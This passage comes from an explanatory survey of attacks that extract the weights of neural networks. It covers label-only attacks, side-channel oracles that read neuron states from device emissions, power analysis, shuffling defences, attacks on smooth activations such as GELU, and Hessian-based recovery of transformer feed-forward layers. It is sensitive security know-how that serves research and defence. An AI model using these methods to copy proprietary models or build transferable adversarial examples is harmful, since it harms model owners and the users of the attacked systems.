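Ito and colleagues then combined the steps into a complete attack on trained networks, in which the attacker uses its own earlier results to recover each layer. This exposed a source of false signatures that raw-output attacks do not have. In deep layers, several dual points can lie on the same flat piece of the label border, and the attacker can mistake that piece for a neuron's boundary. Such a false signature points along one of the measured normals at nearly every dual point in its group, so the attacker can recognise and discard it.

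They extracted networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The extracted copies gave the same label as the originals more than 98% of the time. The six-layer attacks used 400,000 dual points each. Some weights had no effect at any of the dual points they found, so they searched for more informative points and adapted cross-layer extraction to recover those weights. They found no always-on neurons in these networks, so the attack did not test the remedy for such neurons.

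A revised version of Carlini and colleagues' paper also includes a complete attack that uses only labels, but Ito and colleagues point out that the network it targets has artificially constructed weights instead of trained ones. The largest network Ito and colleagues target has 96 hidden neurons, compared with 832 in the 2025 test of separate layers.

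## Can physical measurements split a network into single layers?

An attacker who sees only labels spends most of the effort finding dual points, sorting them by neuron and working out signs. An attacker who holds the device running the network can skip much of this work, because a processor's power use and electromagnetic emissions depend slightly on the numbers it handles. *A Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Non-Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (Coqueret, Sentieys and colleagues, 2024) uses these emissions to study one neuron at a time. Its 2026 revision, *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, presents the method as a way to turn a network of L layers into L single-layer problems.

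### Same state or different state

The attack treats the device as an oracle, which in cryptography is a source that answers one fixed kind of question. The attacker picks a neuron and two inputs, and the oracle returns "same" if the neuron is in the same state at both inputs and "different" otherwise. For h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 2) from the two-neuron example, the inputs (0, 0) and (3, 0) give "different". The attacker doesn't learn which input activates h₁.

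An oracle this weak is easier to build than one that gives the actual state, because the attacker only has to sort emissions into two groups by similarity, without knowing what either group represents. Many earlier physical attacks needed a second device that the attacker could inspect to learn what each kind of emission means. With the weaker oracle, the attacker still needs to know the architecture and the order in which the device computes the neurons, and must be able to send unlimited inputs.

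### From comparisons to a signature

If a neuron's state differs between two inputs, its boundary crosses the line between them, and the attacker can find the crossing by bisection. The midpoint between (0, 0) and (3, 0) is (1.5, 0), which gives "same" when compared with (0, 0), so the boundary of h₁ lies further right. The next midpoint, (2.25, 0), gives "same" when compared with (3, 0), so the boundary lies to its left. The search converges to (2, 0), and after 40 halvings the remaining gap is about 3 × 10⁻¹².

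With raw outputs, an attacker can read a first-layer signature from the change in slopes at a single critical point. The oracle reveals no slopes, so Coqueret and colleagues use only the positions of the critical points. At each one the neuron's sum is zero. If the attacker sets h₁'s first weight to 1 and writes the unknown second weight as a and the bias as c, the points (2, 0) and (0, 1) give

2 + c = 0

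a + c = 0.

The solution is c = −2 and a = 2, which is h₁ exactly. A neuron with n inputs has n unknowns once the scale is fixed, so the attacker needs at least n critical points. The attacker solves the equations by least squares, which finds the weights that best fit all the points. With extra points, small errors tend to average out.

This takes many points, but the attacker wastes none of them, having chosen the neuron in advance instead of sorting the points afterwards.

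### Why the layers come apart

For a deeper neuron, the attacker does the same calculation with the previous layer's outputs in place of the network's inputs. An example is the second-layer neuron g = ReLU(3h₁ + h₂ − 3), where h₂ = ReLU(3x₁ − x₂). The table lists three of g's critical points and the values of h₁ and h₂ the attacker would calculate at each. The last column is for an attacker who has the signs of both first-layer neurons wrong.

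| Critical point of g | (h₁, h₂) with the right signs | (h₁, h₂) with both signs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 3) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1.5) | (1, 0) | (0, 1.5) |
| (1, 0.6) | (0.2, 2.4) | (0, 0) |

The three critical points lie on three different pieces of g's bent boundary. In the attacks on raw outputs, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1.5) each gave only part of g's signature, and the attacker had to merge the parts. But the pairs in the middle column all lie on the line 3h₁ + h₂ = 3, because g's boundary is straight when plotted against the previous layer's outputs. The attacker can therefore put points from any linear region into one set of equations.

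The layers after g don't matter, even if they hide g's change of state from the output, because the emissions come from g's computation. The earlier layers matter only because the attacker calculates values from them. That calculation includes known steps such as pooling, and batch normalisation merges into the neighbouring weights as before.

In principle, the oracle could also reveal state changes that max pooling hides. In the earlier pooling example, u switches at (0.25, 1, 0), but no query can detect this because v is larger there. A device that computes both ReLUs would still leak this switch. However, a device can instead pool first and then apply a single ReLU, because max(ReLU(u), ReLU(v)) equals ReLU(max(u, v)). The oracle would then reveal only whether the larger of u and v is positive. Some critical points would belong to u and others to v, so the attacker would still have to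 sort them.

### One choice of signs per layer

A signature does not determine a neuron's sign, so a layer of 256 neurons again has 2²⁵⁶ possible sign combinations. The emissions collected during bisection form two groups for each neuron, one for each state. If the device processes every ReLU in a layer in the same way, active neurons' emissions resemble one another, and the attacker can match the groups across the layer. This reduces the sign combinations to two, and the attacker only has to determine which matched group is the active one.

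The attacker guesses, calculates the layer's outputs and tries to solve for a neuron in the next layer. If the guess is right, the pairs for g lie on a line. If it is wrong, they are (1, 0), (0, 1.5) and (0, 0), which no line passes through, so the least-squares fit leaves a large residual. The attacker keeps the guess with the smaller residual and makes no further queries. This check doesn't work for the last hidden layer because no ReLU comes after it, but the attacker could see which of the two candidates fits the labels better.

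Coqueret and colleagues used measurements to find the right sign for 99.7% of neurons. But if the mistakes were independent, they would get every sign right in a layer of 256 neurons less than half the time, and one wrong sign can spoil the recovery of the next layer.

### Neurons that supply too few equations

The attacker can use the matched groups to work out whether a neuron that never switches is always on or always off. The copy can leave out neurons that are always off.

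The attacker treats an always-on neuron as a weighted skip connection from its own inputs to the next layer. If the layer has n inputs and m neurons, the equation for a next-layer neuron then contains the outputs of the other m − 1 neurons and the n inputs. The equation is still linear, and solving it gives the always-on neuron's weights up to a factor. It gives the two neurons' biases only as a sum, which the attacker can separate if they can find one critical point of the always-on neuron. Ito and colleagues later used the same idea for label-only attacks.

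Coqueret and colleagues also describe "input-off" neurons, which earlier work had not named. An input-off neuron switches normally, but one of its inputs is zero at almost all of its critical points, so the weight on that input drops out of the equations. Collecting enough useful points can take ten times as many queries as for an ordinary neuron.

The "unreachable" weight of Liu and colleagues is an extreme case. In the earlier example, a = ReLU(x + 5), p = ReLU(x − 1) and q = ReLU(a + 2p − 5), and p is inactive at q's only critical point, x = 0. If a neuron r = ReLU(q − 7) follows, it switches at x = 3, where p is active. If q's weight on p were 1 instead of 2, r would switch at x = 4, so locating r's critical point gives information about this weight that q's critical point cannot.

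The attacker therefore solves for an input-off neuron q through the next layer, as for an always-on one. But q is sometimes inactive, and the attacker can tell from the oracle when it is. At critical points of r, q contributes nothing to the equation if it is inactive, and its whole sum, which is linear in a and p, if it is active.

These neurons become more common with depth, because each layer of ReLUs sets more values to zero. In a 3072-256-256-256-64-10 network, special neurons, most of them input-off, took 1.7 times as many queries as ordinary ones in the first hidden layer and about eight times as many in the fourth.

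### What the attack recovered

The main targets were two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and running in 32-bit arithmetic. One was a fully connected 3072-512-256-64-10 network, and the other was a shortened MobileNetv1 with eleven convolutional layers and an output layer. After the first convolution, the rest come in pairs of a depthwise convolution, which applies a separate kernel to each channel, and a pointwise convolution, which mixes the channels at each position separately. Both are sparse matrices of the kind already described.

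| Network | Parameters | Queries | Accuracy of original | Accuracy of copy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 1,721,802 | 67 million | 54.3% | 54.0% | 93.2% |
| Shortened MobileNetv1 | 5,234 | 456,000 | 59.7% | 59.2% | 88.4% |

The larger network took about 39 queries per parameter, or roughly one bisection per weight. This is close to the 30 that Carlini and colleagues needed in 2020 for a network with one hidden layer, although they had raw outputs in 64-bit precision. The MobileNet took about 87 queries per parameter.

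The copy of the MobileNet is almost as accurate as the original, but the two disagree on more than one image in nine, so they often make different mistakes. Nearly all of this disagreement comes from the output layer. That layer has no ReLU and therefore no critical points, so Coqueret and colleagues trained its 650 parameters on the labels they had already collected instead of solving for them. When they put the true output layer after their eleven recovered layers, fidelity rose to 99.56%.

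That figure is the better measure of the method itself, and it suggests an easy improvement. An attacker who knows the hidden layers could solve for the output layer using points on the border between labels, as in the label-only attacks. Nobody seems to have tried this combination on the MobileNet.

As a baseline, they trained a model with the same architecture on the attack's queries and the resulting labels. It matched the MobileNet on only 21.1% of real test images. But the queries were random inputs, and an attacker with real photographs would train a much better copy.

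The recovered weights also helped attack the original networks. About 96% of the adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake) that fooled the MobileNet copy also fooled the original. For the fully connected network, the share was about 97%.

In software simulations of the oracle with 64-bit numbers, the method was more precise than the 2020 attack and compared better with it on deep networks than on shallow ones. For the 40-20-10-10-1 network, it took about 114,000 queries, compared with 230,000 for the 2020 attack, and the largest weight error, leaving out the output layer, was 2 × 10⁻¹³ rather than 7 × 10⁻⁹. For the shallow 784-32-1 network, it took 1.6 million queries, compared with 600,000 for the 2020 attack. Bisection is a slow way to find one point, but as networks get deeper, more of the 2020 attack's queries go to points it cannot use.

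### Error growth over eleven layers

Even after the split, recovering a layer partly depends on the layers before it, because the attacker calculates its inputs from the weights already recovered. Errors in those weights therefore carry into later layers. The table shows the largest weight error in the MobileNet and the mean error in the values each layer passes on.

| Layer | Weight error, 32-bit | Mean output error, 32-bit | Weight error, 64-bit | Mean output error, 64-bit |
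|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 3 | 0.004 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 × 10⁻¹² | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 6 | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 9 | 0.002 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 11 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 12 (output, trained) | 13 | 17 | 14 | 21 |

In 32-bit arithmetic, the largest weight error grows about 25,000-fold between the first and eleventh layers. In 64-bit arithmetic, the error is 200 million times smaller at the first layer but grows faster, so by the eleventh layer it is only about 2,000 times smaller. Higher precision lets the attacker recover deeper layers, but the attacker loses some of that precision with each additional layer.

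The error grows unevenly across layers. In 32-bit arithmetic, the third layer has a larger error than the sixth because the third is a pointwise convolution and the sixth is a depthwise one. Coqueret and colleagues suspect that pointwise layers do worse because they mix channels, which combines the errors from every channel.

The errors in the output layer are about the same at either precision because that layer came from training. They also matter less than their size suggests, because rescaling all the class scores together doesn't change any label.

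### How often may the oracle be wrong?

All these results assume an error-free oracle. In actual measurements on twelve neurons, a single comparison was right 85.9% of the time.

Bisection magnifies this problem because each answer determines where the search looks next. If the attacker wrongly concludes that h₁ has the same state at (1.5, 0) as at (3, 0), the search continues between (0, 0) and (1.5, 0), where there is no boundary. Even if every later answer is right, the search ends at (1.5, 0), half a unit from the true critical point. An error in the last few steps would shift the result much less.

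A critical point takes about 40 calls to the oracle. If errors are independent, the share of points found without a single error is

0.859⁴⁰ ≈ 0.002,

or 0.2%. With an oracle that is right 99.9% of the time, it is 0.999⁴⁰, or 96.1%. The attack as simulated would therefore fail completely with single measurements.

Repeating each comparison and taking a majority vote reduces these errors. Seven repetitions raise the success rate above 99%, and thirteen raise it above 99.9%. Even with thirteen, a first-layer neuron with 3,072 inputs would have about 120 bad points among its 3,072 equations, and outliers distort an ordinary least-squares fit. Getting every point right for such a neuron would require an error rate of around one in ten million per call, or about 37 repetitions. For the fully connected network, that would increase the number of queries from 67 million to roughly 2.5 billion, though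 a fitting method that discards outliers would need fewer.

Coqueret and colleagues argue that assuming a perfect oracle is not restrictive, since an attack that needs N measurements per comparison takes N times as much work. This is right if the errors are independent. Voting over repeated measurements can't remove an error that recurs every time, for example because two states of a neuron produce nearly the same emissions. Twelve neurons are too few to show how common such cases are among the 832 hidden neurons of the larger network. The published evidence supports the logic of the attack and shows that the leak exists, but it does not include a complete extraction with an oracle that errs at the measured rate.

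### "Black-box" and "pooling"

The paper calls the attack black-box, which in research on physical attacks means that the attacker has no open device on which to learn how to interpret the emissions. Readers from machine learning would expect a black-box attacker to have only inputs and outputs, but this one must also have the device in hand and know its architecture and order of computation. The threat model therefore excludes networks that run only on a company's own servers.

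The claim to have extracted a network with pooling layers also needs qualification. The MobileNet's only pooling layer averages each channel's 4×4 grid, a fixed linear step with no weights to extract. It sits directly before the output layer, whose weights came from training, so the attack did not use critical points to solve any layer after pooling. Nothing in the method rules out doing so, but the experiment tested neither that case nor max pooling.

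The paper's work on depthwise and pointwise convolutions is a more substantial advance. The first version of the paper, from November 2024, argued that a search for dual points works only for fully connected networks. This was too pessimistic, because Sun and colleagues and Li and colleagues have since recovered convolutional networks with average pooling from labels alone. Physical access is therefore no longer the only way to recover layers that are not fully connected.

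### Reading the weights from power use

Most physical attacks on neural networks try to read the weights directly. In correlation power analysis, the attacker predicts how a device's power use would vary over many inputs for each possible value of a weight, and keeps the value whose prediction best fits the measurements. Qaiss and colleagues tested how well this method could recover the weights of complete, trained networks in 16-bit arithmetic. They simulated the measurements, at first without the noise that any real attacker would face.

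A simulated attack of this kind recovers the full key of AES, the standard block cipher, from fewer than ten measurements. For an eight-layer convolutional network with about 550,000 weights, 150,000 measurements were not enough to recover every weight exactly, but 5,000 were enough to make a copy as accurate as the original. An equally accurate copy of VGG-11, which has eleven layers, took 20,000. For the 21-layer ResNet-18, 200,000 measurements were too few even for a working copy, and that single run took about 2,400 hours of graphics-processor time, worth more than $5,000. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have roughly ten million weights each, so the difference in difficulty comes mainly from depth.

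Even a small amount of noise raised the number of measurements needed about a hundredfold. The team then estimated a realistic noise level from a published physical attack and tested EfficientNet-B0, a compact image classifier, at that level. With 12 million measurements, they recovered 34% of the first layer's weights exactly and less than 2% of the second layer's.

This doesn't refute the state-comparison attack. Qaiss and colleagues note that Coqueret and colleagues' oracle targets the states of individual ReLUs. A neuron's state has two possible values, while a 16-bit weight has thousands, so repeated measurements can determine a state even when noise would leave many candidates for a weight. If the device computes every ReLU the same way, the number of repetitions needed should not depend on a ReLU's depth in the network.

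Low precision would still be a problem. A 16-bit floating-point number keeps about 11 significant binary digits, compared with 24 in a 32-bit number, so bisection has to stop much sooner. The MobileNet's first layer lost about five binary digits in 32-bit arithmetic. As a rough extrapolation, a 16-bit version that lost the same number would have first-layer errors near 0.02, not far below the 0.05 that the 32-bit attack reached only after eleven layers. Coqueret and colleagues name networks with reduced precision as the most important open question for their method. Processors that compute many neurons at once are another open question, because the emissions of those neurons overlap.

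Qaiss and colleagues found that even a partial extraction helps an attacker. They kept the early layers they had recovered and trained the rest. The more layers they kept, the less training data they needed to match the original network's accuracy.

### Shuffling the neurons

Hiding or rounding a classifier's scores does nothing against an attacker who reads neuron states from the hardware. Making every ReLU take the same time, a defence against timing attacks, is not enough either. The implementation that Coqueret and colleagues measured did this, and its emissions still revealed the states.

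One suggested defence is for the device to compute a layer's neurons in a new random order on every run. Bisection compares the same neuron at different inputs, but shuffling prevents the attacker from knowing which neuron produced a given emission. Comparing two different neurons reveals little about the boundary of either. But shuffling does not change how many neurons in the layer are active, so a precise enough measurement of the whole layer might still show that some boundary lies between two inputs. The attacker would then have to work out which neuron it belongs to, as in attacks without physical access.

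The device can also leak the random order itself. *Make Shuffling Great Again* (2025) therefore proposes a version of the standard Fisher–Yates shuffling algorithm that is designed for neural networks and resists physical attacks. *Beyond TVLA* (2026) lists other options, including random delays, which make it harder to line up measurements from different runs, and extra convolutional networks placed in front of the protected one to obscure its emissions. Another option is to encode the data so that its emissions reveal less, but researchers have studied this more for cryptographic software than for neural networks.

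Most of this work aims to stop correlation analysis, which needs thousands of aligned measurements of the same weight. The state-comparison attack combines its measurements differently, so a defence that stops one may only slow the other. Coqueret and colleagues suggested countermeasures but left evaluating them to future work.

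## What about activations other than ReLU?

Nearly all the attacks described so far rely on ReLU's sharp bend, where the slope jumps from 0 to 1. Some other activation functions also have a sharp bend, but the slopes on either side differ from ReLU's. Others, including the ones in most transformers, are smooth, so there is no sharp bend to find.

### A second slope

Leaky ReLU returns a positive sum unchanged and multiplies a negative one by a small fixed number, such as 0.01. PReLU (parametric ReLU) does the same, but training sets the multiplier s separately for each neuron. These neurons never switch off, so a boundary separates the inputs that give a neuron a positive sum from those that give it a negative one.

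A network of such neurons is still linear in pieces, with s in place of 0 on the diagonal of D. The identity

PReLU(z) = s·z + (1 − s)·ReLU(z)

shows that a PReLU bends exactly like a ReLU, only less sharply. Suppose h₁ in the two-neuron example, f = 2h₁ − h₂ + 1, becomes PReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 2) with s = 0.25. Crossing its boundary at (2, 0) changes the gradient by 1.5 × (1, 2) instead of 2 × (1, 2). The attacker doesn't know the factor in either case, so the signature comes out the same. The bend gets harder to measure as s approaches 1. In their 2025 work on PReLU, Chen and colleagues (a different team from the one behind the max-pooling attack) recover signatures with the same second differences as before.

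In deeper layers, one critical point now gives a neuron's complete signature, because no neuron in the previous layer is off. But the attacker has to vary all of the previous layer's outputs independently, which is impossible if that layer is wider than the one before it. This limit is looser for ReLU networks because about half of their neurons are off. Chen and colleagues found that the 2020 attack fails on a 10-30-30-1 ReLU network.

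### Finding the sign and the slope together

With ReLU, the attacker can find a neuron's sign by looking for the side where changing its sum has no effect, but PReLU has no such side. At (2, 0), the step ε(1/7, 3/7) raises h₁'s sum by ε and leaves h₂'s unchanged. This step raises the output by 2ε, and the opposite step lowers it by 0.5ε. If the attacker knows that s is between 0 and 1, the larger change marks the positive side, and the ratio 0.5/2 gives s.

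The neuron wiggle works badly because the target neuron contributes on both sides. Chen and colleagues tried it on a 250-200-200-1 network in which every s was above 0.9. It got 49 of the 200 signs wrong in the first layer and 52 in the second, and using at least ten times as many critical points corrected none of them.

They offer two replacements that each recover a neuron's sign and slope together. The first solves linear equations for the output's slopes on both sides of a boundary and compares them as above. The attacker has no good way to refine the resulting value of s, so its error carries into deeper layers.

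The second, neuron splitting, treats each PReLU neuron as a pair, one passing on only positive sums and the other only negative ones. If a next-layer neuron gives h₁ the weight 3, it gives the pair the weights 3 and 0.75. The attacker recovers the first weight from critical points where h₁'s sum is positive and the second from those where it is negative, then merges them like partial signatures. The second weight divided by the first is s, so refining the next layer's weights also refines s. Splitting found all 400 signs in the 250-200-200-1 network. On a 32-16-16-1 network, it reduced the largest slope error from 0.03 to 6 × 10⁻⁸, and the whole attack took about an eighth as many queries.

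Both methods assume that s is below 1, although training can push it higher. For any positive s,

PReLUₛ(z) = −PReLU₁/ₛ(−s·z),

where the subscript is the slope on the negative side. A neuron with slope 0.25 is therefore equivalent to one with its sign reversed, a slope of 4 and a reversed output weight. The attacker can record either version, so the sign of a PReLU neuron is a matter of convention. ReLU lacks this freedom because its slope of 0 has no reciprocal. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Slope and Structure Restrictions*, use an equivalence they call flip-and-scaling to remove the restriction on s. Their attack needs only labels and also handles layers that widen, which they tested on several hundred networks.

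### Turning scores back into outputs

Chen and colleagues tested their attack with raw outputs, with the scores of all classes, and with only the top few scores. For a yes/no classifier with a single score q, attackers can easily calculate the raw output as ln(q/(1 − q)). With several classes, they can recover only the differences between raw outputs from the scores.

The attacker can use these differences as outputs. Suppose three classes have scores 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Setting the first class's output to 0 makes the others ln(0.2/0.7) = −1.25 and ln(0.1/0.7) = −1.95, and these three outputs produce the same scores. Chen and colleagues call this neuron fusion. Because the last layer is linear, subtracting the first class's weights and bias from those of every class produces an ordinary network with identical scores, which the attacker extracts instead.

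If the service returns only the top few scores, the two ends of a search line may share fewer than two labels, so the attacker can't follow the difference between two labels' scores along the line. The attacker then moves both ends inwards until they share at least two labels.

| Network and training data | Access | Queries | Bound on output error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784-60-1, MNIST (4 or 5) | raw output | 4.5 million | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
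| 196-20-20-1, MNIST (6 or 7) | raw output | 670,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 32-16-10, random data | all ten scores | 24 million | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 32-16-10, random data | top two scores | 33 million | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 784-10-10, MNIST | all ten scores | 890,000 | 7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 784-10-10, MNIST | top two scores | 2.5 million | 1 × 10⁻³ |

Hiding eight of the ten scores made little difference to the attack on these two networks. On a 20-10-10 network, the attack failed with two scores visible because it could not reach some of the critical points it needed, but worked with three. All the networks in the score experiments had a single hidden layer. With raw outputs, the team shrank the MNIST images to 196 pixels for networks with two hidden layers. At the full 784 pixels, the refinement step often failed for some neurons, as it did in large ReLU networks.

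### Clipped, stepped and partly curved functions

Chen and colleagues left open the problem of label-only attacks on PReLU networks. A few months later, Qi, Lei and colleagues (2026) demonstrated such attacks, along with attacks on leaky ReLU, HardTanh, ELU and the step function. Their paper, *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks with Various Activation Functions*, covers both raw outputs and labels. The two-normal calculation for dual points suits PReLU and leaky ReLU because the normals on the two sides still differ in the direction of the neuron's weights.

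The other three functions need different treatment. HardTanh clips each neuron's sum to the range from −1 to 1, so each neuron has two parallel boundaries. In the first layer, the distance between them is 2 divided by the length of the weight vector, so the attacker can work out the size of the weights as well as their direction. The sign of the weight vector doesn't matter, because reversing it only reverses the sign of the neuron's output, which the next layer can compensate for.

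The step function returns 0 or 1, so the network's output is constant between jumps and has no slopes to compare. The attacker must instead fit a hyperplane to the positions of the jumps, much as Baum did for threshold neurons. But labels can be unusually informative here, because they change only where some neuron switches. In a network with one hidden layer, each flat piece of the label border therefore normally lies on a single neuron's boundary.

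ELU is linear above zero and exponential below it, so it falls between the piecewise-linear functions and the smooth ones. Qi and colleagues also discuss mixing several activation functions in one network as a possible defence.

### Linear outside a narrow zone

*Smoothness Adaptivity in Constant-Depth Neural Networks* groups common smooth activations by the sharp function they resemble. GELU resembles ReLU, as does SiLU, which multiplies its input z by the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The sigmoid itself resembles a step. Asselineau and colleagues use this resemblance in their Crypto 2026 paper. All three functions are almost straight far enough from zero, so a network of such neurons has regions where it is almost affine, separated by narrow curved zones instead of sharp boundaries.

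For GELU, the approximation improves very quickly. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) uses a bound implying that GELU's distance from its straight line is smaller than the height of the normal bell curve at the same point. SiLU approaches its line much more slowly. The table compares both functions with the line y = z, whose slope is 1.

| Neuron's sum | GELU, gap in value | GELU, gap in slope | SiLU, gap in value | SiLU, gap in slope |
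|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.0000014 | 0.000007 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 10 | below 10⁻²⁰ | below 10⁻²⁰ | 0.0005 | 0.0004 |

The gap in slope matters more here than the gap in value, because the attacker compares gradients. When the weighted sum entering a neuron is 3, GELU's value differs from ReLU's by about 0.1%, but its slope differs by 1.2%.

The attacker finds a curved zone by measuring higher derivatives, which are close to zero where the network is almost affine. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) gives GELU's second derivative as φ(z)(2 − z²), where φ is the normal bell curve. The second derivative peaks at 0.80 where the neuron's sum is zero, and the third derivative passes through zero there, so the two together mark the centre of the zone.

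Suppose both neurons in the example use GELU. At (10, −4), h₁'s sum is 0 and h₂'s is 34. Moving 5 to the left along x₁ lowers h₁'s sum to −5, and moving 5 to the right raises it to 5. h₂'s sum stays far from 0, where GELU curves. To within 0.00003, the gradient is (−3, 1) at the left point and (−1, 5) at the right point. The difference is (2, 4), which is h₁'s signature, just as with ReLU.

### Why smoothness can help the attacker

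Asselineau and colleagues report that signatures are easier to recover for several of these functions than for ReLU. Some possible reasons follow from the mathematics. A ReLU neuron bends only on an exact surface, whereas a smooth neuron curves throughout a band, so the attacker does not have to hit one precise point. Inside the band, the mixed second derivative along two inputs is proportional to the product of their weights. Unlike second differences at a ReLU bend, it therefore shows directly whether the weights have the same sign. A sigmoid is also flat on both sides of its band, so if only one first-layer neuron is inside its band, the gradient is that neuron's signature, with nothing to subtract.

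An activation's symmetry also determines whether the attacker must recover each neuron's sign. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) classifies activations by how their output changes when the input z becomes −z. Negating a sigmoid neuron's input turns its output into 1 minus the original, which the next layer's weights and biases can absorb, so the attacker doesn't need to recover the sign. Negating the input of a GELU or SiLU neuron leaves a linear term, GELU(−z) = GELU(z) − z, as with ReLU, so the attacker still has to recover the sign.

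Rescaling a GELU neuron's weights also changes the shape of its output. With weights (10, 20) instead of (1, 2), the curved zone is ten times narrower. An attacker can therefore work out the size of the weights from the width of the zone, whereas no query can reveal the size of a ReLU neuron's weights.

Asselineau and colleagues show that an attacker who doesn't know the activation function can identify it from the same measurements. The slopes on either side of the zone separate the main families, since a sigmoid is flat on both sides and GELU on only one. GELU and SiLU have the same outer slopes but differ in their second derivatives. Both second derivatives have a central peak with a shallow negative dip on each side, but the depth of each dip is 13.5% of the peak's height for GELU and about 7% for SiLU, whatever the neuron's weights.

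### When the zones overlap

The method needs places where one neuron is curved and the others are nearly straight. At (2, 0) in the GELU example, h₁'s sum is again 0, but h₂'s is only 6. Moving 5 to the left and right along x₁ takes h₂'s sum from −9 to 21, so h₂ passes through its curved zone too. The gradients at the two ends differ by (−1, 5), which combines contributions from both neurons. Here the attacker could take smaller steps and compare gradients inside h₁'s zone, but this doesn't help if another neuron is already curved at the starting point.

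How often this happens depends on how large the neurons' sums are compared with the width of the zones. Consider a layer of 256 GELU neurons, with zones reaching from −5 to 5 and sums that vary independently and normally around zero. At the centre of one neuron's zone, the chance that all the others are outside theirs is:

- about 36% if the sums have a standard deviation of 1,000
- about 1 in 30,000 if it is 100
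- practically zero if it is 1, since almost every sum is then between −3 and 3

Treating the activation as linear outside a narrow zone is therefore a sound approximation when the attacker can make each neuron's input sum very large. In a GELU network without normalisation, multiplying the input by 1,000 does this in every layer. An attacker limited to pixel values between 0 and 1 can't do this, and a normalisation step that rescales each input cancels the effect. Scaling the input also fails for the deeper layers of a sigmoid network, because sigmoid outputs never exceed 1. The curved zones of different neurons overlap more with SiLU than with GELU, because SiLU's input sum has to reach about 16 before its output is as close to ReLU's as GELU's is at 5.

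Large sums also reduce precision. Near 1,000, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.00006 apart, which is coarse for measuring second and third derivatives. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, object that the attack by Asselineau and colleagues requires high precision and may recover only some of the parameters.

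An attack by Zhang and colleagues avoids the problem in one special setting. Some systems that compute on encrypted or secret-shared data store numbers as integers that wrap around when they get too large, like a car's odometer. The wraparound makes the output jump even if the activation is smooth, and the attacker can look for these jumps at much lower precision. The attack recovered all the parameters of widening networks with smooth, unbounded activations.

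### Using the curvature of every neuron at once

Overlap is less of a problem for an attacker who doesn't rely on linear pieces. In *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, Hasan and Vassilev (2026) measure all the second derivatives of each output at one point. These form a matrix, the Hessian, to which each neuron with weights w contributes a multiple of wwᵀ, the matrix of pairwise products of its weights. The matrices wwᵀ are the same for every output, but their multipliers differ.

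In the GELU example, both sums are zero at (2/7, 6/7). Apart from a common factor, the Hessian of f there is

A = 2·(1, 2)(1, 2)ᵀ − (3, −1)(3, −1)ᵀ = [−7 7; 7 7],

with a semicolon between rows. Suppose a second output gives h₁ weight −1 and h₂ weight 1. Its Hessian is B = [8 −5; −5 −3]. The attacker looks for combinations A + tB that could come from a single neuron, which means that their determinant is zero. This happens only at t = 1 and t = 2. The first combination is [1 2; 2 4], which gives (1, 2), and the second is [9 −3; −3 1], which gives (3, −1).

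Hasan and Vassilev applied this idea to small vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. Each target was a two-layer network inside a transformer block, with 64 inputs, 128 hidden GELU or SiLU neurons and 64 outputs. Measuring all the second derivatives at one point took 8,193 queries: one at the point itself, two for each input and four for each of the 2,016 pairs of inputs. Since every query returns all 64 outputs, the attacker can compute as many mixtures as needed without further queries.

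With more neurons than inputs, there is no simple equation for t, so they used numerical optimisation to find 128 directions that fit 16 mixtures together. The absolute cosine between a true direction and its recovered match averaged 0.919 for GELU and 0.940 for SiLU. With only four mixtures, the fit reproduced the measurements well but recovered no direction with an absolute cosine above 0.90, because the problem then has 8,576 unknowns and only 8,320 independent measurements.

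A cosine of 0.92 corresponds to an angle of 23 degrees, which is much less accurate than the best ReLU attacks, which get nine or more digits right. Better measurements would not help much. In one GELU network, using exact second derivatives raised the average cosine only from 0.920 to 0.934, so most of the error came from the fitting step. A neuron whose second derivative is near zero at the chosen point also contributes almost nothing to any mixture, so finding it takes another 8,193 queries at a different point.

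The recovered directions don't include signs, sizes or biases, so Hasan and Vassilev kept the directions fixed and trained the remaining parameters on another 12,000 queries. When they put the result back into the original classifier, the classifier predicted the same label as before on 92.8% of test images for GELU and 95.0% for SiLU. The rest of the classifier was unchanged, so these figures measure the effect of replacing one component, not of copying the whole model.

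The attack also assumes the attacker can send any 64 numbers directly into this inner network, after the block's normalisation step, and read its 64 outputs. Hasan and Vassilev suggest that a service might allow this if it splits a model across machines or lets users call its modules separately. An ordinary prediction service accepts only complete images or text and returns only the final result.

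## How far does the approach reach into transformers?

The feed-forward network that Hasan and Vassilev attacked is one of the two main components of a transformer block. The other is attention, which combines information from different positions in a sequence. Most blocks also normalise the input to each component and have a residual connection around the component. Attention and RMS normalisation have no linear regions, but an attacker can choose inputs that make them simple enough to solve.

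### Why there are no regions to find

A language model splits text into words and word fragments, called tokens, and represents each as a vector of d numbers. Attention compares every token with the last one, q. In a single attention unit, called a head, token xᵢ gets the score sᵢ = xᵢᵀWq, where W is a secret matrix. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the head returns a weighted average. In the simplest version, each token contributes one number, xᵢ·v, where v is a secret vector:

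f = a₁(x₁·v) + … + a_N(x_N·v), with aᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(s_N))

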